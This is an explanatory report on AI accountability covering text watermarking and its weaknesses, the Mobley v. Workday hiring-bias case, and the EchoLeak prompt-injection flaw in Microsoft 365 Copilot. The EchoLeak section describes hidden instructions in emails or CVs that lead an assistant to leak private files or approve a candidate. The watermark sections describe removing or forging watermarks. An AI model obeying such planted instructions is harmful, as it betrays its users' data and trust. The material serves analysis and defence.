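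### How a watermark gets into text

Account records help only if the developer notices the account. A watermark would let someone start with a suspicious column and test it for the mark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, which slightly changes how a model picks its next token.

Before each token, the watermarking software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random number generator, which divides the model's vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The software raises the scores of the green tokens a little, and the model draws its next token as usual. The lists change at every step, so no particular word becomes suspiciously common, and a reader notices nothing. Someone who has the key can rebuild every list and count the green tokens without the model or the user's prompt.

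Let γ (gamma) be the green list's share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens tested and G the number that turn out to be green. A person who knows nothing of the lists will hit green by chance with probability γ each time, which gives γT green tokens on average with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that average:

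z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a column has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each token, and the detector finds 130 green tokens. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. A human text scores at least that high about 11 times in a million under the bell-curve approximation, or 13 times in a million using exact coin-flip probabilities. Anyone who tested a million human-written columns at this threshold would therefore falsely accuse about a dozen authors. With a threshold of 2, they would falsely accuse about 23,000.

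An error rate of a dozen in a million is excellent for an editor deciding which submissions to follow up, but a platform that tests 500 million texts a day would wrongly flag more than 5,000 of them. The calculated rate also assumes that each token is an independent trial. Real writing repeats itself, so a phrase that happens to contain a green token can be counted many times. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Fernandez and colleagues found that this repetition made false alarms more frequent than the theory predicted, and that counting each repeated sequence only once largely fixed the problem.

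### Google's tournament

Raising the scores of green tokens slightly changes the model's word choices, which can lower the quality of the text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids most of this quality loss by using tournament sampling, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2024.

In a small version of the tournament, the model draws eight candidate tokens according to its own probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn several times. A secret key and the few preceding tokens determine three random marks, each 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary. The first round pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first mark from each pair, breaking ties at random. The second round does the same for the four winners using their second marks, and the third round uses the third marks to choose the next token from the last two. Winners tend to have more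 1s than chance would produce, and the detector averages the marks over the whole text to find this excess.

The marks are random and change with the context, so no word has a lasting advantage. Averaged over all possible keys, each word wins as often as the model would have chosen it without a tournament. The experiments in *Nature* mostly used 30 rounds. Running such a tournament would require about a billion candidates, so the software calculates the winning probabilities directly.

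Google tested the method on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no significant difference in how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. This is strong evidence that the watermark does not annoy people, a concern that had been a common reason for not using one. The experiment did not measure how well the watermark survives attempts to remove it.

### Deployment and outside tests

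Google put its SynthID-Text watermark into Gemini and published the code in 2024. In May 2025 it announced a detector portal, at first for journalists, researchers and others on a waiting list. OpenAI had also built a text watermark, and in August 2024 it explained why it had not released it. The watermark survived small edits, but a person could remove it by having another model reword the text. OpenAI also feared that watermarking would stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was also worried about losing business, because nearly a third of users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a rival did not.

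Tests by outsiders support the concern about rewording. In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025), Han and colleagues found that paraphrasing, mixing in other text, and translating into another language and back all made the SynthID-Text watermark considerably harder to detect. Green-list watermarks can survive some rewriting if there is enough text. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked passages, the detector could still find the pattern with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, which is around 600 English words, or the length of a newspaper column.

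*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that anyone who can tell whether a text is still good, and can keep making small changes that preserve its quality, will eventually produce a text that is far from the original and no longer carries the watermark. The proof depends on assumptions about how freely such changes can lead from one good text to another, so it does not show that every watermark is easy to remove in practice. It does suggest that watermarks will catch careless and hurried people more often than a well-funded intelligence service.

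### Short texts, predictable texts and secret keys

Length matters because the pattern is statistical. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, as in the column above, z grows only with the square root of the length. A text of 100 tokens scores 3, and a threshold set at that score would wrongly flag about 1,350 human texts in a million. The Iranian group's social media comments were mostly far too short for a reliable result.

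Predictable text is also difficult to watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues often used a boost that makes each green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If a green word and a red word were equally likely before the boost, the model will now pick the green one 88 per cent of the time. But if the red word had a probability of 99.9 per cent, as the next word of a famous quotation might, the model will still pick it more than 99 per cent of the time. SynthID-Text has the same difficulty, because its tournament has no effect when every entrant is the same word. Legal clauses, recipes and lists of facts therefore carry a weaker watermark than an opinion column.

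The developer must also decide who may use the detector. If the developer keeps it secret, the editor in Florida has to ask the company and take its answer on trust, much as with a threat report. If anyone can use it, a propagandist can keep editing a text until the detector no longer flags it. Secrecy does not protect the key completely either. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović et al., 2024) showed that someone who sends a model enough queries can learn to imitate several kinds of watermark for less than $50. A forger could then attach a developer's watermark to text that its model never wrote, so a positive result is good evidence only where nobody had a motive to frame the developer.

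An editor would also need a separate detector for every developer, and negative results from all of them would prove very little. The detectors would have correctly classified most of the Social Research Center's articles as human writing, even though the organisation that published them was a front.

### A watermark identifies a model, not a person

If the Hoskins column had carried a perfect watermark, the editor would have learned that a particular company's model produced much of the wording. A check would have given the same result for an honest writer in Lisbon who polished her English with that model. The deception lay in Hoskins's identity, which the watermark would not have revealed. Only the developer could have traced the text to an account, by searching its stored conversations, and that account may have been in a false name and accessed through a VPN.

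A developer can build the account into the watermark by giving each user a different key, an option that Fernandez and colleagues examine. This requires much stronger statistical evidence. If a developer compares one human-written column with the keys of a million accounts at a threshold of 4.2, about 11 accounts will match by chance. Reducing the expected number of false matches to 0.001 would require a z of about 6, which takes 400 tokens instead of 200 at the same share of green tokens. Separate keys would also mean the company could trace every text a person writes with its chatbot back to them. Dissidents have at least as much to fear from this as propagandists, and they might be easier to find because propagandists can open accounts under false names.

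### Models that anyone can download

Both methods largely fail with open-weight models. The developer has no records when a group runs one on its own computer, and Mishcon de Reya warns that the more sophisticated groups may choose these models for that reason. Rented models are a partial exception. Many people rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which has account and payment records and perhaps a log, though it may not employ anyone to look for propaganda.

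The watermarks described so far don't help either, because they are added by the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have therefore tried to build watermarking into the model's parameters through training. Gu and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that a model can learn to produce watermarked text without special software, but that it stops doing so after further training on ordinary text. People commonly train open-weight models further, often for innocent reasons, so a developer cannot rely on the watermark surviving.

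Model fingerprinting, which recognises a model from traits it already has or from a secret response its developer planted, offers a little more. *LLMmap* (Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) questioned an unknown chatbot and compared its replies with those of known models. Eight questions were enough to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95 per cent accuracy. This could work on an automated social media account that answers strangers, but not on a newspaper column, because the method requires putting questions to the model.

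An investigator who has only the finished text has to rely on style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a program to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. The differences persisted after another model had reworded or translated the text. But every text in the test came from one of the five chatbots, whereas a real column may come from a person or from a model the program was not trained to recognise. Programs that judge by style can also mistake human writing for AI writing. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers, because the detectors treated plain, predictable phrasing as a sign of AI writing.

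Planted responses are more dependable. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase, and the reply survived a good deal of later training. A developer can use this in a licence dispute to prove that someone's product contains its model. In a covert campaign, it could show that twenty supposedly unconnected accounts run on the same unusual model, which is a useful lead when combined with posting times or payment records. It cannot show who is running the accounts. Agent identifiers, discussed in later cases, are intended to do this by registering the person responsible in advance.

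### What the law requires developers to mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking method must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December under an amendment that the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules but not from this one. However, the law cannot stop someone who downloads a model from removing the marking.

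The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the duty is meant to settle the technical details. Its first draft, from December 2025, was based on the view that no single technique is sufficient, so it combined signed metadata (information attached to a file) with an invisible watermark, and added fingerprints or logs where those were inadequate. Under the draft, developers would also let people check content for free. Text is the hardest case because metadata disappears as soon as someone copies a paragraph into an email, and identification then depends mostly on the watermark.

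Two exceptions would have helped the Iranian group. Developers need not mark the output of a system that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied. The group supplied drafts and asked for improvements, so this exception might have covered some of its articles and not others. Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to generate text on matters of public interest to disclose this when publishing it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that accepts a column does both. This exception is sensible for honest newspapers, which answer for what they print, but here it would have excused the group from disclosure because the group had deceived the editor.

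California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It requires developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also offer a free detection tool, which may not reveal personal information about the user. The disclosure is more informative than the European mark, which need only establish that the content is artificial, but the Californian law covers only images, video and audio, not text. From 1 January 2027 it will also forbid websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering ones that omit the required disclosures. That rule puts a duty on a company regulators can find, but it also excludes text, so it would apply to a fake recording from La Paz but not to a column by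 Ervin B. Hoskins.

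## Bias in hiring software: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. Many large companies use Workday's platform to collect and screen applications. Mobley knew the employers used Workday because he had to create an account on its platform for each one, but he could not see whether the software had scored him or how employers used any score. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

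Parts of Mobley's complaint suggest that nobody read his applications. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there on contract. Software could infer his race and age from his résumé, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men.

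Mobley's 100 rejections do not by themselves prove discrimination. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports testimony that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had that average chance, the probability of 100 straight rejections would have been roughly 1 in 2,700. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are others besides discrimination. Some jobs attract far more applicants than others, and a résumé too weak for one job may be too weak for many similar ones.

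### When a software vendor counts as an employer

The federal laws Mobley relies on forbid discrimination by employers, and they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Workday argued that it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in July 2024, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday a task they traditionally do themselves, rejecting some candidates and moving others forward. It made no difference whether Workday did this with software or with staff reading résumés.

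The agent in this ruling is the company Workday. This avoids a difficulty with Schneier and Sanders's proposal to treat an AI system as its deployer's agent, which is that software, unlike a company, cannot break the law.

Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the employer has made the decision itself, so the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, which employers then use without knowing what it does. The lawyer accepted that the employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin observed that nobody would appear to be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

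Mobley lost on three points. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, since a company can know that its tool has unequal effects without intending them. She also dismissed a claim under California's employment law that Workday had helped employers discriminate, because he had not alleged that any particular employer did so or that Workday knew of it. She allowed him to amend that claim.

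In June 2026 the court let claims under California's employment law continue, even for people who live in other states and applied for jobs there. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday trained and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire* from the law firm Duane Morris. One plaintiff, who has had cancer, alleges that the software can infer illness from gaps in employment history.

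### How far the software uses language models

Much of the software in dispute may not involve a large language model. The plaintiffs now challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job description and reports a match from "strong" to "low". Workday's *Concept* (2023), a page of its administrator guide, attributes the result to "machine learning algorithms" without specifying what kind. Spotlight grades how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

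Since August 2026, employers have been able to opt in to having a large language model assign Spotlight's grades. According to Workday's release note *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), the model checks each required qualification against the résumé separately. Candidates who meet all the basic qualifications get an A or B, and the rest get a C or D. Vacancies opened before an employer's changeover date keep the older algorithm, so two people who apply to the same employer on the same day may be graded by different systems. The employer can also return to the older algorithm later and have applications graded again. An investigator would therefore need to know which version graded each application, and when.

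The age claim covers applications going back to September 2020, so nearly all of them predate this change. The case still matters for language models because Lin's reasoning depends on which task an employer delegates to the software, not on the technique the software uses.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Without a claim of intentional discrimination, the plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. They must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant difference between groups. The employer can defend the practice in a race or sex case as job-related and necessary for the business, and in an age case as based on a reasonable factor other than age.

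The usual first measure of bias is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of adverse impact. If screening software passes 200 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 150 of 1,000 from another, the selection rates are 20 and 15 per cent. The impact ratio is then 0.75, which is below the threshold.

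The ratio does not show whether the gap could be luck. For that, a statistician divides the difference between the two rates by the variation that chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 17.5 per cent. The difference is 0.05 and the expected variation is about 0.017, so z is about 2.9. If the software treated the groups alike, a gap this large would appear about three times in 1,000.

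Suppose a small firm uses the same software, which passes 8 of 40 applicants from the first group and 6 of 40 from the second. The ratio is still 0.75, but z is only about 0.6, and chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. At these selection rates, the firm would need about 460 applicants in each group for z to reach 2, the lowest level that American courts commonly treat as significant.

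Very large applicant pools create the opposite problem. If the software passed 20 per cent of 100,000 applicants from one group and 19 per cent of 100,000 from another, the ratio of the pass rates would be 0.95, which is high enough to raise little concern. But z would be about 5.6, so chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference, and 1,000 fewer people from the second group would have passed.

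An applicant sees only their own results, and a small employer may be unable to tell bias from chance. A vendor could detect bias that neither of them could by combining results from thousands of employers, provided that it compared people applying for similar jobs and knew which groups they belonged to. But Workday told the court that its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data except under a court order, which would prevent it from checking for bias in this way on its own initiative.

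### The age claim and the missing ages

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. They qualify only if the AI did not recommend hiring them and either the employer received its result or the software rejected them automatically. Lin left open whether a "good" match, for example, counts as a recommendation.

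At this stage the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that they were in a similar position. The law firm Seyfarth notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the court gave more weight to Mobley's account of the products than to the evidence against it. That is true, but under this procedure the court examines the evidence more closely only after the parties have exchanged documents. Workday also objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that the large number of possible victims was no reason not to notify them.

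Finding those people was difficult. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, the court accepted that publishing Workday's customer list could harm the company, and proposed that applicants enter employers' names instead. They would have to remember where they had applied, often years earlier, and had no way of knowing which employers had switched on the AI features. More than 15,000 people joined the case.

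In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent far larger groups in a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, so that each person must sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that employers' staff decide whom to reject. It also argues that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation.

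If Workday is right about the expert, nobody has yet made the comparison that the age claim depends on, which is a serious weakness. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used as a proxy for age.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks because people join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down, so their statements would mostly describe rejections whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, older and younger, at both sets of employers.

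Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether any of Workday's tools discriminates.

### Experiments with otherwise equal résumés

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing data by making up résumés that differ only in the name or another detail that suggests race or sex, then comparing the results. Economists first used this method on human recruiters. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

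Wilson and Caliskan (2024) applied the method to language models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The experiment combined 120 names with more than 500 résumés and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of the tests and women's names in only 11 per cent, and Black men fared worst.

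In later experiments, by contrast, chat models often favoured women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Women received higher scores than equally qualified men, while Black men received lower ones. An and colleagues estimated that these gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of candidates in 70 occupations and swapped the names between the résumés. The models chose the woman 57 per cent of the time. The order of the résumés had a larger effect than the candidate's sex, with the models choosing whichever candidate came first in the prompt about 63 per cent of the time.

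Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a model's bias can depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Models that had shown little bias in a simple test then favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. Instructions to avoid discrimination, which had worked in the simple test, no longer prevented the bias.

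Part of this disagreement comes from experimental design. The studies tested different models on different tasks (ranking by similarity, scoring one résumé, or choosing between two), so their results cannot be averaged into one figure for "AI bias". Developers have also replaced many of those models since. An employer needs a test of the model it uses on the task it needs done.

Names also reveal little about age, the subject of the claim that has advanced furthest against Workday. *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault et al., 2025) found that when ChatGPT wrote résumés for people with men's and women's names, it described the women as younger and less experienced, and when it rated résumés, it favoured older men. This suggests that a test of age or sex alone could miss a disadvantage for older women, though it is not evidence of a general bias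 against older applicants.

### Whether a human reviewer corrects the software

Workday's defence relies partly on recruiters making the final decision. If recruiters notice and correct a biased recommendation, it does little harm. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 participants choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the system favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

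The participants were not choosing real colleagues, and professional recruiters might be more careful. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives some reason to doubt that they would be. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions and were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

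Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave 181 recruiters software recommendations of varying quality. Those who expected a very accurate system made less effort and judged candidates less accurately than those who expected a mediocre one. A human reviewer is therefore a rather weak safeguard unless the employer checks how often reviewers overrule the software, and for which applicants.

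### Bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the best-known audit requirement for hiring software, since July 2023. Employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Repeated violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 each, which accrue daily according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

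The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the employer may then face a lawsuit under other laws. The law also requires no figures for age or disability, so a tool with perfect audit results could still discriminate by age, as the 15,000 people in the age claim allege happened to them.

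In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide whether their own tools meet this definition, so an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that uses no such tool from one that ignores the law.

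In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement and found it ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years, and the city's helpline had misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Waiting for complaints works especially poorly here because an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

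Even a careful audit covers only part of a product's use. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside analysis of how Spotlight graded applicants for Workday's own jobs. The analysis found no evidence of disparate impact, but it covered only the five types of job with the most applications in the New York area and left out anyone who had not stated their sex or race. Workday warns that results may differ for other employers. The auditors finished in March 2026, more than four months before Workday offered grading by a large language model, so their results apply to the older algorithm.

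### Colorado's replaced law and the federal retreat

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone further, requiring developers and deployers of systems used in important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess the risks of their systems. The legislature postponed the Act's effective date from February to June 2026, then replaced the Act in May 2026.

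The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and drops the duty of care and the risk assessments. Deployers must instead tell people when they use such a system, explain an unfavourable decision, and let the person correct wrong data and ask for human review. Mobley would have learned more from these disclosures than from a rejection email, but they would not have revealed a disparate impact, because an explanation of one decision does not compare groups.

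The federal government has moved away from disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's case in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Applicants can still sue because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but enforcement now depends more on those applicants, who cannot see the data.

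*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which tests whether an AI system's scores count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they do, applicants could gain the right to see and dispute the information about them, as they can with a credit report.

### Résumés pasted into a general chatbot

Audits and vendor lawsuits both depend on the employer having bought an identifiable product. But a recruiter can also paste 30 résumés into a general chatbot and ask for the best five, perhaps adding that the team is young and energetic. The impact ratios of the employer's audited software, however good, don't measure bias in this shortlist. The shortlist depends on the model, the recruiter's instructions and the order of the résumés, so a colleague with the same 30 files might get a different five.

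Local Law 144 could apply if the recruiter relied on the chatbot's ranking, but an employer cannot commission an audit of a tool it does not know its staff are using. Nor can anyone calculate selection rates if the only record is in the recruiter's chat history. The employer would still be responsible for discrimination in its hiring. The chatbot's developer might be harder to sue than Workday, because the employer never delegated screening to that developer. But a chatbot that chooses five candidates does more than the spreadsheet in Lin's example, and no court has settled whether it is closer to the spreadsheet or to Workday's software.

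An employer that wants to allow this use could give recruiters one approved model and one set of instructions, shuffle the résumés before each run, and store every result. Over enough vacancies, those records would give an auditor the necessary selection rates. A small firm would still have too few applicants to detect a modest bias, unless it pooled its results with those of other firms using the same model and instructions.

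## Attacks hidden in the text a model reads: EchoLeak

Job applicants can also try to manipulate the software that screens them. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, one of its technical directors. It gives the example of a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV for the recruiter's language model to approve them for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model may follow the hidden instruction. In June 2025, Microsoft had disclosed that its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had been vulnerable to a more damaging form of prompt injection. The researchers who found the flaw named it EchoLeak.

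### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Most software can keep instructions and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer's name in a database, for example, it can send the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. This prevents SQL injection, which attackers learned in the 1990s and which involves typing database commands into boxes meant for data such as names. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

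A language model receives commands and data through the same channel. When an assistant answers a question about someone's email, its software joins the standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved messages into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates the next token from the whole sequence. Markers can show where an email begins, and developers train models to ignore instructions that appear after such a marker. But nothing in the model's design enforces this learned behaviour, so an email with the right wording can still change what the model does.

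Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which users themselves try to talk a model out of its rules. Jailbreaking a chatbot to get help with a fraud is misuse, and the developer can close the account. In a prompt injection, the user is usually a victim. The attacker may have no account with the developer, and the harmful action appears in the log under the name of the user or the agent. Account monitoring like that OpenAI uses to find violent users could therefore lead to the wrong person. Unless the log also contains the text the model read, an investigator may be unable to tell an attack from harm an agent caused without an attacker.

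### What EchoLeak exposed

Copilot works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft programs, and can search a worker's email and files to answer questions. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security spent about three months working out how it functioned. They found that an outsider could send a worker an email that led Copilot to gather internal information and pass it to the outsider.

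SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack could begin when the worker asked Copilot an ordinary question on a related subject, because Copilot would find the email while looking for an answer. The worker did not have to open the email or click on anything. The information at risk included stored documents, Teams chats and earlier conversations with Copilot. According to teiss' *Microsoft Copilot flaw could have let hackers steal data*, Copilot's default settings contained the flaw, which potentially exposed most customers.

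Microsoft had anticipated such attacks and given Copilot a filter for prompt injections and restrictions on how information could leave, but the researchers got past all of them. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the flaw as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes these attacks to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": a system can read private data, reads text from strangers, and has some way to send information out. Removing any one of the three would stop the theft but make an email assistant less useful.

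Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May, and announced on 11 June that it had fixed the flaw. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or "high". The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that an attack could reach beyond Copilot into other systems, and the database's analysts did not.

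Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after the announcement. This reassurance depends heavily on Microsoft's own records, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Copilot would also hide where the instructions had come from, so a victim could not have traced the leak.

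### What each party could have prevented

A real attack would have involved five parties. The attacker could have prevented all the harm by not sending the email, but attackers are often anonymous and in another country.

OpenAI developed the models that Microsoft used in Copilot. A developer can train a model to resist hidden instructions more often, but the developer does not decide which files the model can read in another company's product.

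Microsoft, which makes Copilot, decided to let strangers' emails and a company's private files reach the model together. It also controlled the routes by which information could leave. It could have closed one of those routes, or stopped Copilot from searching private files while handling an outsider's email.

The customer, a company that had given Copilot to its staff, could have reduced the damage by limiting which files Copilot could search, but could not see or repair the flaw.

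The last party is the person whose information leaked, perhaps a former employee whose medical note was in a shared folder. That person could not have prevented the leak and might never have heard of Copilot.

### Blaming the attacker, the best-placed company or several parties

Holding only the attacker responsible, on the grounds that nobody else meant any harm, would leave most victims with no one to claim from and give companies little reason to make their assistants safer. European data protection law already rejects this approach. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, after hackers stole millions of people's records from it. The court held that the hackers' involvement did not by itself excuse the agency, which had to prove that its security had been appropriate. It also held that a successful theft does not prove that security was poor, so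 a careful organisation can still defend itself.

A different rule places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm most easily, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. For EchoLeak this was clearly Microsoft, because a repair on its servers protected every customer, while thousands of customers would each have had to study a product they could not inspect.

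Microsoft had also been warned. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An email could make that version of Copilot collect data too, but nothing leaked unless the user clicked a link. The earlier report makes it hard to call EchoLeak unforeseeable, but it does not prove that Microsoft was careless, since several reasonable defences can all fail. Making Microsoft pay even if it had been careful would be strict liability, which the Georgia judge refused to impose on OpenAI for false statements.

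The party best placed to prevent an attack also depends on the product. If a firm builds its own agent, connects it to the firm's bank account and lets it read email from anyone, the firm could prevent a theft more easily than the model's developer could.

Sharing the loss according to fault handles such cases better, but a victim may have to pursue several companies for small sums. The EU's data protection regulation avoids this by making each organisation responsible for a breach liable to the victim for the whole damage, and the organisations then divide the loss among themselves. Suppose a clinic's assistant leaks the records of 300 patients, and a court awards each patient €300. The patients can claim the full €90,000 from the clinic, which is the organisation they know. If the product's maker was 80 per cent at fault, the clinic can try to recover €72,000 from it, although a liability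 cap in their contract may limit the amount.

This arrangement seems the fairest of the three to the person whose data leaked, and it still puts most of the cost on the company that could have prevented the harm. But dividing the cost depends on traceability, and the product's maker holds most of the evidence.

### Vulnerability numbers, deadlines and patches

Security specialists have their own division of labour for handling flaws, which settles who must act but not who must pay. A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the product's maker. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can tell which flaw is meant. The maker writes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, and customers install it.

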